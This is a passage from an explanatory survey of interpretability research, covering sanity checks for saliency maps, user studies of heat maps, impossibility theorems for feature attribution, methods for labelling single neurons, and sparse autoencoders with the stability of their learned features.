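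Integrated gradients can fairly be defended here, because the two maps compare the digit with different images. A value of zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one. If the user shifts the baseline along with the data, the difference between input and baseline stays the same and so does the map. But the user then has to know how the data were prepared and which baseline is neutral, and the method provides neither. Kindermans and colleagues expected choosing a baseline to be harder still for sound and text, where people cannot easily check the result by eye.

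### Randomised weights and labels

The best-known test checks whether a map depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others as trained. Their networks included Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs and smaller networks on MNIST and on pictures of clothing. They compared the old and new maps by eye and with several measures, mainly rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

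Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed on any network or dataset tested, even when no learned weights remained. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no training. Grad-CAM passes the test by itself but fails when multiplied by guided backpropagation, so combining the two methods was less reliable than using Grad-CAM alone.

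Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several stages of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. The rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the shape of the picture shows through whatever the gradient is. This effect is especially strong on MNIST, where the background is zero.

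For a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, because it has learned no connection between images and their true classes. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the integrated gradients maps for legitimate ones. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed.

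Passing soon became a selling point, as the title of *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) suggests. But in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task can determine whether a method passes. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that highlights the digit may be right for the trained network and reasonable for the random one. The maps would then match even though the method was not at fault.

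They therefore built tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. They fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network. It also passed their other tasks, as did plain gradients.

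This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the network. But for an ordinary photo classifier, the map still looks much the same with the learned weights removed. Yona and Greenfeld judged their maps by eye, and they don't recommend guided backpropagation. They conclude that the test, when done carefully, is too weak to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises the test, specifically the version that starts from the output layer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the test to networks that locate several objects in an image, and singles out EfficientDet-D0 as a detector whose explanations pass.

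### Whether heat maps help people

If a heat map explains a network, people who see it should get better at predicting what the network will do. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), with 280 online workers and a network that answers questions about images. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 as a test. Some workers predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

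Workers who were told after each practice image what the network had done predicted its failures about 13 percentage points more accurately than workers without feedback, who scored 62.7%. They predicted its exact answers correctly 51.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% without feedback. The researchers also showed workers Grad-CAM maps, maps of the network's attention and bar charts of its confidence, during practice, the test or both. These explanations made no statistically significant difference on either task. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

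The maps did contain usable information. A small classifier given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% when it was given general image features instead of the map. The classifier learned from far more examples than the 50 each worker saw, so its accuracy is only loosely comparable with theirs, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues decline to compare the two.

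Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that saliency maps slightly improved people's predictions of a network's output. Their 64 participants had to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones with the network's outputs, which included successes, misses and false alarms. Half of the participants also saw heat maps of these examples, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Participants who saw the heat maps were right 60.7% of the time, and the others 55.1% (p = 0.045). This is an average of 8.5 correct answers out of 14 instead of 7.7, and random guessing would give about 7.

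The maps led people to mention specific image features that the network was sensitive to, but people could not easily apply this to a new photograph. Alqaraawi and colleagues concluded that researchers should look beyond explanations of single instances. This difficulty shows, in users, the limit on generalising across inputs described in the previous section.

Heat maps have done better on easier questions. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both gave the same answers. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and people lost trust in it once they saw which regions it used. But that classifier had only two classes and one deliberate, obvious flaw, and Alqaraawi and colleagues consider it unclear whether the result would hold for more complex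 networks. Trust is also an unreliable measure. Lai and Tan found that highlighting words in reviews raised people's trust in the predictions of a simple fake-review classifier, even when the words were chosen at random.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* what people can validly conclude from an attribution score. Users of these scores want to know how the output would change if one feature changed moderately. For example, a rejected loan applicant may ask whether raising their credit score would help, and a doctor may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. The theorems cover every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

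The core of the argument needs only one input. Keep the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, and compare three functions:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score of x | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x up to 1, then flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2x up to 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness forces the score to be 1 in every row, so a user who has only the score cannot tell which function produced it. Yet raising x slightly from 2 leaves the first output unchanged, increases the second and lowers the third. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a network can be a sum of such functions, one for each feature.

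Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that decides between two hypotheses about the network, such as "increasing" and "decreasing", from the scores alone. If the test must hold up for every network the hypotheses allow, then:

chance of recognising the first hypothesis + chance of recognising the second ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second assumption.

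The theorems have exceptions. For linear models, the scores identify the behaviour. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient distinguishes a sensitive output from an insensitive one without error, while complete and linear methods can still fail because they depend on the function's behaviour far from the input. A user can also always change the feature, run the model again and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With a maximum slope of 1, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the input after five runs for one feature. For ten features together, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Occlusion, the crudest of the 2013 methods, is closer to this approach than integrated gradients is.

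The theorems concern every function a network could compute, but training may produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ten trained networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but all five methods were close to guessing on images.

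The image result has a narrow scope. The experiment treated each pixel as a feature, varied one pixel at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and did not include Grad-CAM. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already questioned whether a pixel is a sensible unit of attribution, since its meaning depends on the pixels around it and changes with brightness or contrast. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports that doubt by proving that scores for separate features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can succeed on the same functions.

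### Was there no pressure to generalise?

The 2018 complaint that nothing had pressed interpretability methods to become general or composable is wrong about generality in the case of attribution. Simonyan and colleagues presented gradient maps as a generalisation of an earlier technique, and Selvaraju and colleagues did the same for Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients, published a year before the complaint, was derived from axioms meant to hold for any deep network. Its inventors, who worked at Google as Olah did, tried it on models of images, text and chemistry. These researchers wanted methods that would generalise across models and tasks, and they largely got them.

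The axioms did not produce explanations that generalise across inputs, since each map still describes one image. They may also have drawn attention away from composition. Implementation invariance requires a method to give the same scores for any two networks whose outputs are always the same, so the pixel scores cannot show which of two internal routes a network took. Morcos and Leavitt doubt that this is always desirable, because somebody who cares about the intermediate layers wants a method that can distinguish such networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes its scores through every layer, and its rules can give different maps for equivalent networks. Sundararajan and colleagues criticised it for this, in line with the standard then in favour.

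### Heat maps since the rise of language models

Vision researchers still publish saliency maps and run the 2018 test on them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, an image classifier designed so that people can interpret it patch by patch. When its developers randomised the weights, its maps changed considerably. They infer that the model uses the highlighted regions, but the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

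Attribution to the input also works on text, with a score for each token instead of each pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues did this in 2017, using a list of zeros as the baseline for a word. But several of the early advantages are weaker for a chatbot than for a classifier. A chatbot has no short list of classes to explain, and it generates its output one token at a time, so explaining a paragraph takes a hundred maps or more. Highlighted words are also harder to check at a glance than a highlighted dog.

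A similar dispute arose over attention, the part of a transformer that determines which tokens each token draws on. Researchers began to display attention weights as explanations, and by 2019 others were questioning whether the weights explained anything. Barez and colleagues liken this debate to the earlier one over saliency maps. Their 2026 survey gives input attribution only about one of its nearly 130 pages, but this overstates the decline in interest because the survey is about internal mechanisms. Davies and Khakzar attribute the shift to researchers wanting to know what general-purpose models had learned in training more than why they gave a particular output. They add that explaining individual outputs remains crucial in areas such as healthcare. Researchers now apply the arithmetic of attribution inside the network, where tools such as Anthropic's attribution graphs use it to link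 learned features.

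## Matching single neurons to concepts

While some researchers scored pixels, others studied what individual hidden neurons respond to. They usually labelled a neuron with a concept, such as "bed" or "brackets". The label means that the neuron's activation rises when the concept is present. People often also take it to mean that the network uses the neuron to process the concept, but showing that requires different experiments.

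### Three ways to label a neuron

The simplest way to match a neuron to a concept is to run many inputs through the network and look at those that activate the neuron most. If the top 15 photographs all show a bed, "bed" is a reasonable first guess. But photographs of beds often also show pillows, lamps and bedroom walls, and we can't tell from the photographs alone which of these activates the neuron.

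Feature visualisation builds an input instead of searching for one. It starts from noise, computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats. Neuron A in the first section has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, so each step brightens its first pixel and darkens its second. If brightness must stay between 0 and 1, the pixels end at 1 and 0, where the activation is 2.2. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used images optimised this way to avoid spurious correlations like the one between beds and pillows.

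An optimised image can also mislead. Morcos and Leavitt repeat Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random noise that looks like television static. The "optimal" input for such a neuron may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images the neuron normally responds to.

The remaining way is to compare the neuron's activations with data that people have labelled. This needs a large dataset and can only find concepts that the dataset contains, but it measures how well a label fits the neuron.

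### Network Dissection and the overlap score

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The researchers scored whole channels, which they called units, in four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
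2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with the labelled ones across the whole collection.

The comparison is called intersection over union:

score = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Here is an invented 4 × 4 image, in which "lamp" means that only the human label covers the pixel, "neuron" that only the unit's region does, and "both" that the two overlap:

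| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | – | lamp | lamp | – |
| Row 2 | – | both | both | – |
| Row 3 | – | both | neuron | – |
| Row 4 | – | – | – | – |

The regions share three pixels and together cover six, so the score for this image alone is 3/6 = 0.5. Suppose a second image contains a white vase but no lamp, and the unit marks four pixels of the vase. The shared pixels stay at three and the total rises to ten, so the score across both images falls to 0.3.

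Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two equally large regions reach it when they share about 8% of their area. However, a high threshold would rule out common concepts altogether. A unit's region covers only about 0.5% of the collection, so its score for a colour that fills a tenth of all pixels cannot exceed about 0.05, even if every pixel in the region has that colour. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

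Online workers also checked the labels for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise kinds of places. Its last convolutional layer has 256 units, and the workers agreed with earlier human-written labels for 194 of them. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels for those 194 units, while a second group of workers accepted 91% of the human ones. So about 138 of the 256 units got an automatic label that people found descriptive. In the first layer, 57 of the 96 units were interpretable. These units respond to simple patterns that are harder to name, and the workers accepted only 37% of their automatic labels.

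The most informative experiment tested whether single neurons are more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons. In 2013, Szegedy and other researchers had reported that they were not. Bau and colleagues rotated the space of the 256 neurons, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though a network that undoes the rotation in its next step gives exactly the same answers as before. Concepts therefore align with this network's neurons far more than chance would produce, although the network's accuracy doesn't depend on that alignment.

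Network Dissection generalises well as a method. It needs only forward passes, and Bau and colleagues applied it to two dozen networks of several designs. The results varied between networks in sensible ways. For example, a network trained to colour greyscale images had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

### Why single neurons were attractive

Some of the most persuasive examples came from networks trained on text. Barez and colleagues describe how Karpathy and others inspected individual neurons in recurrent networks in 2015 and found neurons that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks or brackets, and how long the current line was. Recurrent networks read text in order and carry activations forward from one step to the next. In 2017 Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked sentiment, meaning whether the writing was favourable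 or unfavourable, in a network trained only to predict text. Nobody had trained these networks to track brackets or judge sentiment, so the neurons seemed to show what the networks had learned on their own.

Neurons also have practical advantages. The model's architecture defines them, so researchers studying the same model study the same neurons and can list them all. Identifying neurons doesn't require training a second model, whereas learned features depend on how such a model is trained.

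Morcos and Leavitt trace the practice of describing what single units respond to back to neuroscientists' recordings from nerve cells, citing work by Adrian in 1926 and by Hubel and Wiesel in 1959. Bau and colleagues compare their own procedure with the way neuroscientists study biological neurons. Morcos and Leavitt also suspect a psychological reason for the practice. Nobody can picture a space with thousands of dimensions, so it is appealing to look at a single neuron instead.

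Artificial neurons are much easier to study than biological ones because a researcher can delete any of them and run the same input again. This method, called ablation, is one way to test whether the network uses a neuron for the concept it is labelled with.

### Deleting selective neurons

In 2018 Morcos and other researchers used ablation to ask whether neurons that favour one class matter more than the rest. Their measure, class selectivity, compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite class with its average on all other classes:

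selectivity = (average on the class − average on the others) / (average on the class + average on the others)

A neuron that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5 for selectivity. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. According to Morcos and Leavitt, experiments suggested that highly selective neurons were no more important than confusing, unselective ones, and perhaps less important. Networks with more selective neurons did no better on new images, and in some comparisons did worse.

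Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the deletions but also measured accuracy for each class separately. One unit in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy barely reflects such damage, because a 23-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

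Other units behaved in the same way. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Deleting a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Deleting the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while deleting random units had almost no effect. Each class had only 200 test images, so the largest of the 365 drops would be above zero by chance alone, but chance would not explain why the classes that lost the most accuracy matched the pictures that activated the unit. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the 2018 finding for overall accuracy. The two results are compatible because selective neurons matter for particular classes but hardly affect average accuracy.

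Morcos and Leavitt point out another limitation of ablation. Deleting a neuron from a trained network can show that the network relies on it, but not whether the network had to learn it. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. These networks performed about as well as ordinary ones, sometimes better, and were more robust to corrupted images in a follow-up study. A network can therefore do without selective neurons, though the bed unit shows that an ordinary network can still use the ones it has.

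The sentiment neuron did worse in this kind of test. Morcos and Leavitt report that when Donnelly and Roegiest deleted it in 2019, the network could detect sentiment almost as well as before. Evidently, other parts of the network also carried the information.

Even that result doesn't prove that the neuron contributed nothing, because several neurons can have the same effect. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". They measured how much deleting neurons changed the model's next-word probabilities, on a scale where 0 means no change. Deleting all six gave a typical change of 4.99.

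They then deleted nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and tried keeping every subset of the six. Keeping the whole group gave a change of 0.06, and keeping none gave 4.56. Removing any single neuron from the group left the change between 0.06 and 0.07. Keeping only the strongest neuron still limited the change to 0.68, but the other five could compensate when it was removed. Someone who deleted one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of the six was involved in "an". Another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, lacked this redundancy, and deleting a single neuron from it raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37.

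Morcos and Leavitt want researchers to state predictions that could fail. The hypothesis that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague to test, and finding some selective neurons would prove little. A stronger hypothesis is that deleting neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. They would also test whether deleting directions that mix many neurons does more damage. The "an" experiment suggests deleting groups of neurons as a further comparison.

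### Neurons with several meanings

A label can also fail because the neuron responds to several unrelated things, as the GoogLeNet neuron does to cats and cars. Anthropic (2023) calls such neurons polysemantic. Because many neurons are polysemantic, it concludes that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

Network Dissection can hide the problem because Bau and colleagues kept only the best-scoring concept for each unit, even if the unit passed the threshold for several. They show one GoogLeNet unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They describe these as generalisations, which is fair for the four-legged animals but less convincing for the jets.

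The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. This idea led many researchers to replace neurons with features learned by sparse autoencoders. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if every unit in Bau and colleagues' network had a single clear meaning before the rotation, each unit would mix many meanings after it, although the number of features would be the same.

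Estimates of how many neurons are interpretable have changed greatly. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer language model, Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, meaning that no hypothesis about it was possible. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In 2026, Cammarata estimated from preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood.

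Part of this gap comes from better tools and newer models, and part from how people count. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. Cammarata also says the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one regards as a single concept. On this account, apparently unrelated meanings often developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

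Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Adding only one concept at a time is a weaker property than having only one meaning. A neuron could still respond to cats in one photograph and cars in another, so its label would have to depend on the context.

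### Using a label on new data

Shone and Dunlap also recall that many researchers had stopped trusting neuron labels because Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset used to produce them. A neuron's top examples can only come from the dataset being searched, so the same neuron may look like a detector of legal phrases in one dataset and of formal writing in another.

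Network Dissection has this dependence because it sets each unit's threshold at the level that 0.5% of its activations exceed on the chosen images. Adding thousands of photographs of beds could raise the threshold for a bed unit and remove its weaker responses to sofas from the marked region. The label also depends on the list of concepts. For one unit, human annotators wrote "windows" and the program assigned "chequered", and the two labels imply different responses to a photograph of a chequered tablecloth.

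The remedy is to treat the label as a prediction and test it on new material. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons in a Qwen language model and write a short description of each neuron. A second model, given only the description, judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, an easy contrast because random text is unlikely to come close to the concept.

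A harder test used the descriptions to simulate the neuron's activations token by token. Replacing a deleted neuron's activations with the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage in the range where the neuron fires strongly. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. These results cover one model, and Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Still, the results show that many labels hold on text that wasn't used to write them, at least for strong activations.

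A label may predict when a neuron activates without describing what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The existing automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used information about both when neurons activate and what they do to choose neurons as detectors of harmful text. These detectors generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

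### Using a label in another model

A neuron's index, like an attention head's, doesn't carry over to a separately trained network, but a label can still describe what to look for there. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from different random starting weights and got similar numbers of detectors each time. That comparison covers how many concepts had detectors, but not whether they were the same concepts. Shilov and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Gurnee and colleagues, who in 2024 found families of neurons that recur in independently trained GPT-2 models.

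Matching neurons is easier after finetuning, or further training of an existing model, because each neuron keeps its number. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in finetuned models with its counterpart in the original and found that finetuning reuses the neurons' earlier functions, so an auditor can start from the original model's labels. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons helped auditors find behaviours that finetuning had hidden in a model. For unrelated models, the auditor has to find each neuron's counterpart first and then test its label again.

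### Using labels inside a larger explanation

The best case for composing neuron labels comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They used 300 pairs of sentences of each type to find the neurons with the highest attributions, and 40 new pairs to test them. In the test, they replaced every neuron outside the circuit by its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb form. With "nothing" meaning that they had replaced all the neurons, their measure of faithfulness is:

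faithfulness = (preference with circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference of full model − preference with nothing)

If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with an empty circuit and 3.65 with the circuit being tested, faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.9. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons was nearly perfectly faithful. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller at the same faithfulness.

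Arora and colleagues attribute the result to two changes. The first was to use the neurons of an MLP block instead of the block's output, which mixes them together and which earlier comparisons had used. This made circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons are special here because each one passes separately through a nonlinear function, so rotating them beforehand would change the computation. The second change was to replace integrated gradients with an attribution method that holds the nonlinear parts fixed for each input. This method needs one backward pass instead of ten and usually found better circuits.

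Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and used attribution to select 257 neurons. An earlier project had automatically generated 20 descriptions of each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. Using these descriptions, they chose 23 of the neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, produced capitals of other states. One neuron, whose description linked the word "is" to state capitals, could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

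The labels only partly pass the practical check for composing. Different labels would have led the researchers to choose and group different neurons, so the story about Texas depends on them. But the attributions and faithfulness scores are calculated without the labels and would have stayed the same, so a faithful circuit is no evidence that its labels are right. The steering experiments test the labels directly, but only for the 23 neurons with the most meaningful descriptions, not the other 234.

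The other obstacle is that even a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, according to Arora and colleagues. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their prediction error within 2.9% of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many labels for a person to read for every token, even if the labels are accurate.

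Grouping neurons would shorten the list. Shilov and colleagues have automated the search for groups that recur across millions of prompts. Groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. On the other prompts, the computation may be spread over more neurons, or the search may have missed the groups involved.

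## Learned features as replacements for neurons

From 2023, many researchers trained a second network to find new units instead of grouping the original network's neurons. They did so because neurons would be the wrong units to catalogue under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features' directions in activation space then have to overlap.

### Three features in two dimensions

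A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Three features can still share it if their directions are 120° apart:

feature 1: (1, 0)

feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose that only feature 2 is active, with a strength of 1, so that the layer's two activations are −0.5 and 0.87. To read a feature back, one multiplies the activations by its direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products:

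reading of feature 1 = −0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = −0.5

reading of feature 2 = −0.5 × −0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 1

reading of feature 3 = −0.5 × −0.5 + 0.87 × −0.87 ≈ −0.5

Features 1 and 3 are absent but still get nonzero readings. This is called interference, and a ReLU removes it here because both readings are negative. If features 1 and 2 are active together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and each of the two reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. The arrangement works only if the features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.03% of inputs.

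*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports experiments in which small networks compressed features into fewer numbers and recovered them through a ReLU. When features were often active, a network with two dimensions and five features represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When features were sparse, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72° apart, so an active feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour's reading, which a ReLU alone doesn't remove because it is positive. A bias of −0.31 cancels this interference but also lowers the active feature's own reading to 0.69. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same effect more generally, noting that a nonlinear step can suppress rare, small interference but shrinks the true values as well.

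In the three-feature example, the first coordinate is non-zero for all three features and the second for two of them, so each coordinate mixes several features. Listing the three directions instead would give one entry per feature. The toy networks show that superposition can arise in training, but not how common it is in large language models.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder tries to infer them from a large collection of activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder. For a list of activations x:

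f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f holds the activations of the learned features and is usually much longer than x. The function σ makes most of its entries zero and none negative. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Researchers call the full list of directions the dictionary. Training reduces this loss:

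loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f) + α L_aux

The first term is the squared difference between the activations and their reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The third, which only some versions include, trains dead features, which have stopped activating, to reconstruct what the other features missed.

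Reconstruction error alone would not identify the right directions. A dictionary that contains feature 2 can reconstruct the example's activations (−0.5, 0.87) with one feature activation of 1. A dictionary with the directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) needs feature activations of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. Both reconstructions are exact, so only the sparsity term favours the first dictionary.

The first version for language models used a ReLU and set S(f) to the sum of the activations, known as the L1 penalty. This penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be active. TopK autoencoders avoid the penalty by keeping the k largest activations and setting the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

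The method generalises easily in the sense that it runs on any layer of any network. The larger hope was that it would produce a reusable catalogue of units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). Researchers could cite a unit from a canonical set much as chemists cite an element.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well without recovering the features that produced them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of those features. Real models come with no list of true features to check against, so tests on them have to be indirect.

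### Two runs on the same data

If a dictionary records what a network contains, a second training run should produce roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The two runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

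Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two runs to maximise their overall similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45°). The two runs shared 42% of their features. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in only one run.

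Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other run had no similar feature. Someone who trained only one dictionary would have seen no sign that this feature depended on the starting weights.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise with 96 runs on one layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if a close match to its decoder direction appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. The result depended heavily on the design:

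| Design | Average features active | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The design with the most reproducible dictionary also lost the most information. More training reduced the unstable share of the TopK dictionaries until it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

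Unstable features also contributed less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features fire rarely, and this still degraded the reconstruction much less than removing the stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features tended to mention word fragments or punctuation, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings.

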